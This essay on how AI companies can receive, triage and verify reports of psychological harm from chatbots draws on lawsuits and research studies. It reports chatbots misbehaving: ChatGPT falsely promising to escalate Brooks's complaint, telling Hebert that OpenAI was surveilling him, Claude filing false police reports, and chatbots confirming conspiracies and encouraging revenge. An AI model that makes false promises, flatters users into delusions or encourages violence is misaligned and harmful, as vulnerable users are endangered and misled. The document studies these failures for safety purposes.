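*What is unreasonable conduct and why does it happen?*, part of a manual from the New South Wales Ombudsman in Australia, estimates that unreasonable conduct is a problem in 3 to 5% of cases but can take up 25 to 30% of an organisation's resources. These figures come from feedback rather than a formal study. The Ombudsman's *Understanding the approach and framework* recommends allocating resources by the merits of a complaint and managing the person's conduct separately. For example, a company could limit someone to one email a week and still investigate the allegation in the first email as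 thoroughly as anyone else's.

The manual tells staff not to diagnose people, because they rarely have the training or enough contact to do it properly. It also warns against terms such as "vexatious" and "querulous", which can prejudice the next person who opens the file. A note that someone "telephoned 14 times on Tuesday" is more useful than a note that they are difficult, because a colleague can check it and it describes behaviour that may change.

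One part of the manual would work badly for chatbot harm. It advises staff to decline complaints "or aspects of complaints" that are clearly illogical or have no evidence behind them, and gives unsupported conspiracy theories as an example of an unreasonable argument. A man who writes that OpenAI is following him may have got the idea from ChatGPT. The company can decline to investigate the surveillance claim, but it should still look up what ChatGPT told him. The manual allows staff to decline only part of a complaint in this way, but a hurried reviewer could easily reject the whole message.

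### Does silence turn reporters into plaintiffs?

Paul Hebert, who has worked in technology for 30 years, tried to reach OpenAI before he sued. In the podcast interview *A Disturbing AI Story Big Tech Never Wants You to Hear* (A Beginner's Guide to AI, 2026), he says that in the spring of 2025 ChatGPT told him that OpenAI was watching him and that he was in danger. It advised him to close his blinds, stay indoors and have his family call every hour. He says he contacted the company about 100 times to ask whether he was safe. A support chatbot promised an answer within two or three days, and about 20 minutes later he received a request to rate the service. He found one of OpenAI's lawyers on LinkedIn and sent the conversation to the lawyer's office, and the lawyer's account blocked him. Hebert took the silence as confirmation that the company was angry with him.

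On 6 May 2026 Hebert filed a 54-page complaint without a lawyer. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI did not answer four written notifications about suicide between June and August 2025. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged his request for his personal data within 43 seconds but did not fulfil it for more than four months. Hebert says in the interview that he deleted his account a week after making the request, and that OpenAI told him the data no longer existed. In a public statement about the lawsuit he blamed "institutional silence". OpenAI had not commented publicly when Tech Observer reported the case.

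Hebert used many of the same methods as the persistent complainants in the Australian study, including sending repeated messages by several routes and appealing to outside authorities. But the New South Wales manual defines unreasonable persistence partly as refusing to accept a final decision, and Hebert said he had never received one. A company that counts messages to identify difficult people should start counting only after it has given a real answer, so that it doesn't penalise people for its own delay.

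Brooks, Doe and Hebert all say that they reported harm before they sued, but three cases can't show that better replies would have prevented the lawsuits. Brooks and Doe did get replies, including some sympathetic ones. People who were satisfied with an answer, or who gave up after being ignored, rarely appear in court records, so nobody outside the company can compare their numbers. A lawsuit also usually depends on finding a lawyer. Hebert says he approached several firms that represented other plaintiffs against OpenAI, and none took his case.

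Lester and colleagues found no evidence that careless or hostile treatment helps create persistent complainants, though they had hoped to. Staff thought the original complaint had been handled appropriately for 53% of the persistent group and 46% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone in the study had gone to an ombudsman because an earlier complaint had failed, and the researchers relied on staff impressions instead of asking the complainants. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a good first reply can prevent. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Prevent or minimise unreasonable complainant conduct* advises that people who feel heard are more likely to respond well even to bad news, but this is practical guidance, not an experimental result.

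Hebert believes that a single reply would have been enough if it had explained that the chatbot made the story up and that he was physically safe. He may be right, but he is judging with hindsight. ChatGPT had also told him that OpenAI was trying to intimidate him, so he might have read a reassuring email as part of the plot. Replying would still have been worthwhile, whether or not it prevented a lawsuit, because by his account the silence made him more frightened, and a short answer would have taken the company very little effort.

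### The company's lawyers and its safety staff

When a report could lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers may prefer staff to write as little as possible, while its safety team needs to question the reporter, read the log and record what went wrong. A document that helps the team fix the model may also help the plaintiff. A support agent admitted to Brooks that the safeguards had failed, and Brooks's lawyers later quoted the admission in their complaint. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's lawyers told staff to ignore Brooks, Doe or Hebert, but a company whose agent is quoted in a lawsuit has an incentive to make later replies vaguer.

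Ignoring a report is also legally risky, because a plaintiff can use the unanswered warning to argue that the company knew of a danger and did nothing, as Doe's lawyers do. A cautious company lawyer might therefore want a prompt investigation, even if they also want to keep its findings private.

One remedy is to have safety staff investigate every report in the same way, whether or not the reporter is suing, while a separate group handles the defence. The safety staff would decide whether to change the model, and the lawyers could not close an investigation or delay an urgent fix. However, a safety team that works independently of the lawyers will produce documents that a plaintiff may be able to obtain. In the United States, confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice are usually protected from disclosure, although the underlying facts are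 not. Both groups also work for the same employer, so their separation depends on the company's willingness to let an investigation embarrass it.

Drug companies face the same conflict, and US regulations reduce it a little. A company that sends the FDA a report of a suspected side effect doesn't have to admit that its drug caused the harm, and can deny that it did. This lets staff pass on a report before anyone has determined the cause. But a plaintiff can still use the report to show that the company had received a warning. An AI company could put the same disclaimer on its case files, but without a similar regulation, a court would give it less weight.

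Companies may also worry that repairing a product will be taken as an admission of fault. US federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent or that the product was defective. Plaintiffs can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this.

That protection is weaker in California's state courts, where many of the ChatGPT cases are. California's rule on later repairs covers negligence claims, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state Supreme Court held that it does not cover strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product without having been careless. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists strict liability among Brooks's claims, so his lawyers may be able to tell a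 jury that OpenAI later made ChatGPT less sycophantic. The court in *Ault* doubted that letting juries hear about repairs would discourage companies from making them, because a company that left a mass-produced product unsafe would risk many more lawsuits. That argument seems to apply well to a chatbot as widely used as ChatGPT, but only if enough of the people it harms can sue.

Companies can often avoid the problem by choosing their words carefully. Hebert wanted a reply explaining that chatbots invent things and that nobody was coming for him. OpenAI could have said both without admitting fault.

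### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots make it much easier to complain. Hebert says ChatGPT encouraged him to contact powerful people and explained how to demand his data from OpenAI. Doe's former partner produced documents faster than he could read them. Anyone can now generate a letter of more than 100 pages in an afternoon, whereas in 2004 writing one took considerable effort and was a fairly good sign that the complainant was unusually persistent.

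Chatbots have also made other warning signs from the Australian study less useful. Lester and colleagues found that 42% of persistent complainants misused legal terms, compared with 2% of the others, and that half used repeated capitals. A chatbot can add legal language to an ordinary person's complaint, or remove the capitals from one written by someone very disturbed. The researchers had suggested that staff could use such features to spot people at risk early, but warned that this would be "worse than useless" unless it led to better help.

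Software developers have already had to handle large numbers of AI-written reports. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who found security flaws in it. In January 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end, after volunteers had spent much of their time disproving plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%.

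Curl removed the reward because it attracted people who hoped to be paid for a guess. An AI company can't do the same with harm reports, because it pays most reporters nothing and doesn't control what a court may award. It also shouldn't reject a report because a chatbot wrote it. In 2025 a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of suspected problems, and dozens turned out to be real.

People also filed false reports before chatbots existed. Orac recounts how James Laidler tested VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and a staff member later asked his permission to remove it. An AI company can detect many false reports sooner by checking the conversation log first. This also helps a sincere reporter who has attached 300 pages, because the reviewer can read the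 conversation first and the attachments later.

When a chatbot seems to have written a report about delusions, the reviewer should also consider the sender's safety. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a complaint about ChatGPT is probably still talking to it, and may be showing it the company's replies.

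## What should the reporting form ask, and what should the first reply say?

The table compares the routes for reporting harm that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CHAI offer in late 2026. CHAI runs an app in which adults talk to AI characters. The details come from OpenAI's instructions, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, CHAI's *Safety Center*, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, which reproduces part of Anthropic's rules.

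| Company | Inside the chatbot | For relatives and other non-users | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs-down button, then "Safety or Legal concern" | Public web form | Acknowledgement of the web form |
| Anthropic | Thumbs-down button | Public web form, or email to the safety team | None promised |
| Google (Gemini) | "Bad response" button, then "Offensive / Unsafe" | None described; reporters must sign in | Trained staff review feedback, but Google promises no reply |
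| CHAI | Report option for a character or message | Safety team's contact details | None promised |

The mother in Utah who could not find a telephone number for OpenAI would find one today, but an AI agent would answer. According to OpenAI's *AI phone support*, the agent can't file a report, connect her to a person or guarantee a follow-up. If she opened the support chat on the website instead, she would meet another virtual assistant before any human joined. In *How can I contact support?*, OpenAI tells people to include details such as the account's email address, the steps that led to the problem, the time zone and the browser version, and to leave out personal or sensitive data. These instructions are sensible for a failed upload, but her report consists almost entirely of personal and sensitive data.

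Her best route would be OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*. It asks, where possible, for web addresses and, if the content is illegal, the specific law it broke. Her son's private conversation has no public address unless he creates a shared link. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, she could report that link without signing in. She would also have to attest that her report is "truthful, accurate, and complete", which is difficult when she may have seen only part of the conversation. She could still send the form without an address or a law, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to act without enough information.

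Wei and Heim (2025) noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that some AI developers had no way for the public to report harm, and that existing forms did not always seem to capture the harm that occurred. The companies in the table now have a way to report, but their forms are still better suited to reporting prohibited content than to reporting harm to a person, such as a son who has stopped sleeping.

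### Reporting through the chatbot

Some people will ignore all these routes and ask the chatbot to pass on their complaint. Brooks did this, and ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate his complaint. A company can prevent such false promises by either giving the chatbot a function that files a report or training it to say that it cannot file one.

OpenAI has chosen to be honest about what its telephone agent can't do. Its help page tells callers whose call ends early, "Do not assume a report, escalation, account review, or follow-up was created." A caller who has been awake for three days probably won't have read that page, so the agent should say this during the call. A chatbot could say, "I can't contact the company's staff. Nobody will see this as a report unless you send it yourself. Here is the form."

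A working report function in the chat would be better, because a distressed person who has to start again on another page may give up. The chatbot could draft a report from the conversation and let the user correct it before sending. Requiring the user's approval would also reduce the risk of a model filing false reports by itself, as Claude did with the Philadelphia police. The company's software should then issue a case number somewhere the model can't write, such as an email or the account settings, because a model that can invent an escalation can also invent a case number.

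The company should test either arrangement in long, emotional conversations, because a model that answers a single question correctly may not do so after three weeks of agreeing with someone. An easy measure is how often the chatbot promises to contact staff when no matching case exists.

### The questions

A form for harm reports could be as short as this:

1. Is anyone in danger now? Has anyone stopped sleeping, stopped taking medication, or talked about hurting themselves or someone else?
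2. What did the chatbot write? Copy its words if you can.
3. What happened after that?
4. Roughly when was the conversation, and may our staff read it?
5. Were you using the chatbot, or are you writing about somebody else?
6. How can we reach you?
7. What else would you like us to know?

Reporters should be able to send the form after answering any one of these questions. No study has compared this design with others, so the order and wording are judgements, though evidence supports several of the choices.

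The question about danger comes first because a frightened or exhausted person may not finish the form. Annotators for *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, a 2026 paper on sorting patients' messages, similarly began by deciding whether the writer, or someone the writer described, had active symptoms and was not already under care. If someone reports danger, the form should immediately show local emergency and crisis numbers. CHAI already puts these at the top of its safety page. In the United States, people can call or text the 988 crisis line, which also advises people worried about a loved one, according to the California Department of Public Health.

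The question about danger needs concrete examples because a delusion can distort the answer. The Virginia complainant who feared assassination would have answered that they were in danger, but perhaps not mentioned having been awake for more than 24 hours. A man in a manic state may feel better than ever and answer that he is not in danger, but he can still report that he stopped his pills last week. The examples must also not suggest that someone reads the answers overnight if nobody does.

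Asking what the chatbot wrote before asking what the person thinks it means helps separate allegations the company can check from beliefs it can't. The man from the earlier example might answer question 2 with "It told me my pills were blocking the message" and question 7 with "It has chosen me to save the world." A reviewer needs both answers, but only the first describes a chatbot reply to look for. The questions should also be worded neutrally. If the form asked "Did the chatbot encourage a false belief?", someone who still held the belief would say no because he thought it was true, while someone with a lawyer would know that saying yes could help his case.

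Many incident forms are highly technical. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a 2026 paper, includes a form with fields for the model's version, release date and architecture, such as whether it is a transformer. An engineer reporting for a company can answer these questions, but a user usually can't. The company can look up the version itself. The form also explicitly lets the reporter say that the harm fell on someone who wasn't using the system, an option well worth copying.

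People reporting a conversation should not have to copy it out. Google attaches the conversation automatically when a signed-in user sends feedback, which helps people who can't write a clear summary. But Google also collects uploaded files and personal content that Gemini obtained from connected apps, so the user may disclose much more than one bad reply. A company could show the user what it will attach and let them remove files.

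The permission in question 4 should cover only the investigation. According to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, anyone who reports content gives the company the right to access that content to improve its services. Someone who wants a dangerous reply investigated may not want their breakdown used to develop a product, so the company should ask permission for that separately. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years but disconnects it from the user's account. This protects privacy but could stop staff from connecting a second report with the first, so reporters should be able to choose to keep their feedback linked to their account.

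Free text lets a company discover harms that it did not think to list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same argument for reporting systems run by regulators, which can reveal risks that no one named in advance. A menu written in early 2025 would probably have had no option for "it told me that staff were on their way". The company can add categories later if it keeps the original words. Even a small text box helps. Replika suggests that users who report a message add a brief comment such as "Replika ignores me". That comment might be the only clue that the user depends on the app.

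A company should accept incomplete reports for much the same reason that drug regulators require only four basic items. Anthropic wants safety reports to include enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem, which is reasonable to ask of a researcher who has found a flaw but not possible for a user whose problem developed over three weeks. Wei and Heim suggest that companies reporting severe incidents to a government could send a short notice first and the details later, and individuals could do the same. The California report proposes requesting more documents for more severe incidents. That suits a company with a legal department, but the worst-affected individuals are often the least able to provide documents.

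Relatives often know things that the user can't or won't report. Wei and Heim cite an emergency department study in which healthcare providers identified the most new incidents, but patients and their families helped identify others. They also cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. So people who use a chatbot inside another company's app will probably complain to the app's maker, which may need to pass the report to the company that built the model.

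Some reporters will want to stay anonymous. James, who secretly planned to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, would have been unlikely to give the company his name. Wei and Heim find that fear of reprisals deters people from reporting, but that anonymity can make follow-up impossible. A company could accept anonymous reports and explain that it won't be able to reply or send help.

Finally, everyone who leaves contact details should get a case number, so that they can add to a report instead of starting again. OpenAI welcomes good-faith reports of harmful content, but it also warns that excessive messages and duplicate cases may lead it to restrict someone's access to support or to its products. A person who can't tell whether the first report arrived will naturally send another. Before a company limits anyone for sending duplicates, it should make sure that they had a case number.

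### Can a language model sort the reports?

A company with hundreds of millions of users will want software to rank its reports by priority. A language model can read free text, but the way a person writes may affect the priority the model assigns.

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested whether the way patients write changes the advice they get from language models. They altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged, including adding typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, and more dramatic or uncertain wording. Four models then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a doctor, or have a test or referral. Dramatic wording made the advice about managing at home change about 13 percentage points more often, and typing errors made it change 7 points more often. The models also tended to recommend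 less care after the alterations, including for patients who needed it.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten doctors. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%). When the researchers made the wording more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

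The rewriting might have changed the medical facts by accident, so the team repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. Across changes in tone and gender, the doctors' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen's by 13. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 1.3 points but started with the lowest accuracy. So a model that does best on tidy messages may be a poor choice for disordered ones.

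In this study, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and changes in wording often made this worse. In the 2025 study, recommendations shifted towards too little care. The two studies used different models and methods, so a company can't predict from these results whether distress will move a report up or down its queue.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, a 2026 paper, found much smaller effects. Adding emotional statements to medical exam questions changed the models' accuracy only modestly and in no consistent direction, even when the emotion was extreme. The results probably differ because an emotional opening leaves the exam question itself intact, whereas a distressed person's emotion runs through the whole account. Harm reports are more like the patients' messages than like exam questions.

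A model can also interpret a message correctly and still give it the wrong priority. *Script Gap*, a 2025 paper on health messages in Indian languages, describes a message about a patient with stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The model interpreted the message correctly but rated its urgency differently depending on the script it was written in. A company that checks only whether its software summarises reports accurately would miss this error.

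All these studies concern medical advice, and newer models may do better. A company can find out by testing its own system with pairs of reports that contain the same facts. Here is a calm version of one report:

> On 3 May your chatbot told me that my pills were blocking the message, so I stopped taking them. I have not slept since Sunday.

And a distressed version:

> PLEASE someone read this. it said my pills were BLOCKING the message, 3 may, so i stopped them and i havent slept since sunday i cant do this

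Suppose the company tests 200 such pairs. The software gives both versions the same priority in 160 pairs, ranks the distressed version lower in 30 and ranks it higher in 10. The priority differs in 40 pairs, or 20%, even though the net shift downward is only 20 pairs, or 10%. If distress were equally likely to move a report in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. The company should also submit the calm versions twice to see how often the priority changes when the wording doesn't. If it changes for eight of the 200, randomness in the model can explain only about a fifth of the 40 differences.

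Distress should sometimes raise the priority, since "i cant do this" may be a sign of danger that the calm version lacks. The software should therefore score the danger to the person separately from the seriousness of what the model allegedly wrote, and distress may raise only the danger score. A third version could add "I have been chosen to save the world", to test whether a delusion lowers the score for the same allegation about the pills. People who understand psychosis should check that the versions contain the same facts.

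The annotators in the 2026 paper on patients' messages followed two rules that would also suit harm reports. They judged each message by its most severe sign, and when they could not decide between two neighbouring levels of urgency, they chose the higher one. Under the first rule, a threat of suicide in the last line of a complaint about billing would set the priority of the whole message. The rules will also produce more false alarms, which delay other reports, so a company has reason to test how common they are. Until it has run such tests, it should not let software close a harm report that no person has read.

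### Two replies to the same man

Clinicians commonly advise against arguing with a delusion, which may lose the person's trust, and against playing along with it, which gives the person new evidence for it. They suggest acknowledging how the person feels, then turning to practical matters such as sleep, safety and who can help. This advice comes largely from clinicians' experience of talking to people face to face, so a technology company will need some judgement to apply it to an email.

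The man who stopped his pills and believes that a chatbot has chosen him to save the world could easily get a reply like this:

> Thank you for sharing this extraordinary experience. We understand the gravity of what you have discovered. Our senior team is monitoring your case as a critical incident. Please keep this matter confidential while we investigate.

An agent could write this with good intentions, because most of it is ordinary customer-service language. But "what you have discovered" confirms the mission, and "monitoring" suggests surveillance. The request for confidentiality might stop him from telling his family. He would also learn nothing about his pills or his lack of sleep.

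A better reply would be:

> Hello, I'm Ana from the safety team. I'm a person, not a chatbot. Thank you for telling us about this. You wrote that you stopped taking your pills and haven't slept since Sunday. That sounds exhausting, and I'm concerned about you. Please call your doctor today and tell them both things. Ask how to restart your pills safely. If you might hurt yourself or someone else, call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 at any time. Is there someone you trust who could be with you today? Our chatbot can write untrue things, including about you and about medicine. Our company has not given you a mission or any other task. Your case number is 48213. May I read your conversation from 3 May to see what the chatbot wrote? You can just reply "yes". I'll email you again by 5 p.m. on Thursday, even if I have no news.

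Ana starts with his health because it is the most urgent matter and something they can agree on. She suggests calling a doctor instead of telling him to restart the pills, because some psychiatric drugs are dangerous to restart at the full dose after a gap. The phone numbers are for the United States, and a reply to another country would need local ones.

Ana contradicts part of his belief. Hebert wanted that kind of correction from OpenAI, and a company that avoids the subject leaves the chatbot's version unanswered. But Ana states only what the company knows about itself and its product. She doesn't try to prove that nobody has chosen him, and doesn't call him deluded or offer a diagnosis. If he disagrees, she can repeat the point once and return to the subject of his sleep.

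The reply should not include promises the company may not keep. Ana can't honestly assure him that nobody will look at his account, because she has just asked to read the conversation. The company should label automatic acknowledgements as automatic, and should not claim in them that staff are "carefully reviewing" a report nobody has opened. It should also turn off satisfaction surveys for harm reports, so that nobody in Hebert's position is asked to rate the service while still waiting for an answer.

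Someone who believes the chatbot has given him a mission may show it the company's reply and ask what the reply really means. Before using a standard reply, the company could therefore paste it into test conversations where the user has that belief. If the chatbot interprets "has not given you a mission" as a coded confirmation, the company needs to fix the model as well as reword the reply.

### When the belief is that the AI is conscious

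Some people who report harm will believe that the chatbot is alive. Researchers who study AI consciousness have received so many emails from such people that they wrote a public guide, *When AI Seems Conscious*. One of them explains in *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* that the guide's main points are that today's AI systems are probably not conscious, though nobody can be certain, and that the question is still worth taking seriously because future systems could be.

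A company could send this guide to someone who is curious or uneasy after a strange conversation. Believing that an AI might be conscious is not a sign of illness, and treating it as one would insult many reasonable people. But a man planning to free ChatGPT, as James was, might take "nobody can be certain" as permission to continue. Ana could tell him that experts think today's chatbots are probably not conscious but can't rule it out, and that a chatbot's request for rescue is not evidence that it needs rescuing. If he has also stopped sleeping, she should write about that first and leave the guide for a later email.

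## How can a company check a report against its own records?

Suppose the man who stopped taking his pills agrees to let Ana read his conversation of 3 May. She can then examine the suspected cause directly, which a drug-safety assessor can almost never do. She can see what the chatbot wrote, what the man had written just before, and how the conversation continued.

If he alleges that the model wrote one clear sentence, Ana may only need to find it and read it in context. In a harder case, she can also run software over long stretches of conversation, test whether the model gives the same reply again, and look for similar replies to other users.

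### Finding the conversation

Ana looks through his account for 3 May in his time zone and the days on either side, because he hasn't slept since Sunday and could easily have the date wrong. She saves a copy straight away in case he or an automatic deletion schedule erases the original. She also notes which version of the model wrote the replies. Outsiders often can't identify the model. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and could not tell which model nine of them had used.

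If Ana finds nothing, the man may still be right. He may have used a second account or another company's chatbot, and a search for "pills" would miss a reply that called them "the medication". A screenshot could help, mainly by giving her a phrase to search for. It is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can change the words on a web page before capturing it, or instruct a chatbot to write something shocking. A mismatch with the log doesn't prove forgery, because some chatbots let users regenerate a reply. Ana should check whether the log includes the versions he discarded.

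A company may no longer have the conversation a report describes, because the user deleted their account, as Hebert says he did, or because the company deletes conversations on a schedule. To study a year of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) had to use ones that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. A click on the thumbs-down button may therefore preserve evidence that would otherwise be deleted.

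If the man used another firm's app that runs on the company's model, that firm may have the only full record of the conversation. It will also have the instructions it gave the model, which the man never saw and which may explain the reply. Ana can't complete the check without the firm's help.

### Reading the chatbot's side

Ana should judge the chatbot's replies separately, because the man's own messages may be full of his mission. Moore and colleagues did this for 391,562 messages, using 28 labels that each apply either to the user's messages or to the chatbot's. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbot's labels include endorsing a delusion, dismissing contrary evidence and claiming an ability it lacks. ChatGPT's promise to Brooks that it was alerting OpenAI's staff would fall under the last of these.

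One user in the study believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff or die trying. A reviewer who assessed only the user would see a threat. A reviewer who also assessed the chatbot would see that it suggested he try to bring her back first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. Across the study, chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them. (One passage of the paper puts this at 17%, but its introduction and its chart both give a third.)

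Ana should also check whether the chatbot agreed with a false belief, as well as whether it introduced one. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude's replies risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common reason was that Claude had flattered the user and confirmed what they already believed. It rarely made up false information outright. Suppose the man wrote, "I think my pills are blocking the message," and the chatbot answered, "You're right to trust that." His report that the chatbot "told" him so would be slightly wrong about who raised the idea, but right that the chatbot endorsed a dangerous belief. A reviewer who checked only whether the chatbot raised the idea first would wrongly dismiss the report.

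The surrounding conversation can change what a reply means. If the man had asked for a short story about a prophet who throws away his medicine, the same sentence might be harmless. Moore and colleagues revised their labels several times to separate role-play from sincere statements, but their software, which processed each message with only the three before it, still made mistakes. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a more thorough method for detecting one-sided emotional attachment. A language model assesses the user's and the chatbot's messages in turn, using the whole conversation so far, and repeats each assessment independently. This takes more computation, but three messages may not be enough to show that a conversation that began as fiction became sincere two weeks ago.

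### What classifiers can add

Ana can read one evening's conversation herself, but Brooks's was more than a million words long. Adler studied it with Brooks's permission, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed and published as part of its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each classifier uses a language model to label a message yes, no or unsure on one question, such as whether the chatbot uses a pet name for the user.

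Adler's chart, which Tech Justice Law Project reproduces in Brooks's complaint, covers one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT:

| What the classifier looked for | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

These results support Brooks's account because they suggest that ChatGPT flattered him throughout this conversation, not just in a few replies. Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had not said whether it was using the classifiers itself.

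The results don't show how ChatGPT treated other people, or even how it treated Brooks the rest of the time. According to a note on Adler's chart, the rate of flagging varies by conversation. The chart also gives no false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that a classifier flags by mistake. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) introduced the classifiers and tested each on a small set of OpenAI's own examples. The paper treats the classifiers' results as a description of general patterns, not as "a high-precision description of individual interactions".

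A company would need to run the same classifier on ordinary conversations to interpret the 83%. If it flagged 20% of replies to people who wanted help with a spreadsheet, Brooks's conversation would be very unusual. If it flagged 75%, the classifier might be flagging politeness as flattery, or ChatGPT might have been flattering nearly everyone. People would have to read a sample of the flagged replies to find out which.

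If one flag is enough to mark a whole conversation, long conversations are also more likely to be marked by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent. A conversation with 10 harmless replies then has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and a conversation with 200 has about an 87% chance. The people who use chatbots most would look the most troubled, even if every reply they received was harmless.

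Phang and colleagues propose a correction. They calculate how likely it is that a random sample of K messages from the conversation would include at least one flagged message:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

N is the number of messages, m is the number flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. If a classifier flags 2 of 200 messages and K is 10, the score is about 0.10 instead of 1. Adler's figures don't need this correction because they are shares of messages.

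Moore and colleagues show how much human checking matters. Their software, a version of Google's Gemini, matched the majority view of human readers on 77.9% of 560 test judgements. Because suicide and violence are so serious, two of the researchers also read every message the software flagged for either. They upheld 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts. A company that acted on the violence flags without reading the messages would have been wrong in nearly two in five cases.

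### Why a report makes a classifier more useful

The same classifier can be nearly useless on random conversations and very informative on reported ones. In this invented example, it catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Real failures occur in one in 1,000 random conversations but, as in the earlier medication example, in one in five reported conversations.

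| | 100,000 random conversations | 1,000 reported conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 200 |
| Real failures flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 | 8 |
| Chance that a flagged conversation is a real failure | 8% | 96% |
| Chance that an unflagged one is a real failure | 0.01% | 2.5% |

Even an unreliable person's report is therefore useful, because it directs the software to a conversation where a failure is much more likely. But the company should not close a case just because the software didn't flag it, since 2.5% of the unflagged reports describe real failures, well above the 1% that justified a $50 check in the earlier example.

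### Replaying the conversation

If Ana finds the reply about the pills, she knows that the model wrote it once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies, and this one might have been a rare accident. An engineer can check by giving the same version of the model the conversation through the man's last message and collecting many new replies. Sharma and colleagues collected 32 replies to each prompt in one experiment, which would be a reasonable number to start with.

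If four of the 32 replies tell him to stop his medication, the company has a serious and repeatable fault. If none do, the fault still exists but may be rarer. A model that gave the dangerous reply 8% of the time would have about a 7% chance of producing none in 32 attempts. The engineer would need about 300 replies, all without the dangerous advice, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and even that rate could affect many people on a popular service. Even if the replay produces no dangerous replies, the log still shows that the man received one.

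The replay has to reproduce the setup the man was using, including the company's hidden instructions to the model, his own settings, and anything the chatbot remembered from earlier conversations. Engineers often test models through an API, the connection that outside developers use, and this may leave out some of that setup. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how models respond to disordered and conspiratorial thinking, compares the API with the chat interfaces that people use, because researchers almost never test those interfaces.

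The model version matters just as much. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged an invented user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model responded more cautiously. An engineer who replayed a complaint about an old model on a new one might see a sensible reply and conclude that the man had imagined the problem. If it can, the company should run the old version to check whether his complaint was fair and the new one to check whether other users are still at risk. This requires keeping a working copy of any version it retires.

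A replay works best for a single reply. If an engineer resent all the user's messages from a three-week decline, the model's new answers would differ from the old ones and the user's later messages would stop making sense. If ChatGPT had told Brooks on the first day that his idea was already well known, his next message would not have been about warning the security services. The alternative is to have another model play the user and respond to whatever the chatbot writes. This shows whether the chatbot tends to worsen such a user's decline, but not whether it would have done so with Brooks.

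### Looking for people who have not complained

After confirming the reply, the company should look for others like it. It can search for the exact phrase, then for replies with a similar meaning, starting with the version of the model that the man used. It shouldn't rely on more complaints to find them, because many of the people affected may be pleased with what the chatbot wrote.

The best evidence for this comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used software to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Roughly 1,100 conversations (0.076%) received the most severe rating for beliefs, which covered replies that confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information. In some, Claude treated ordinary events as proof that relatives or the intelligence services were conspiring against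 the user, with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that went against their own values. For example, people who sent a message that Claude had drafted sometimes regretted it at once. Someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong and can complain, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful. A company that relied on complaints would therefore overestimate how common regretted messages are relative to delusions.

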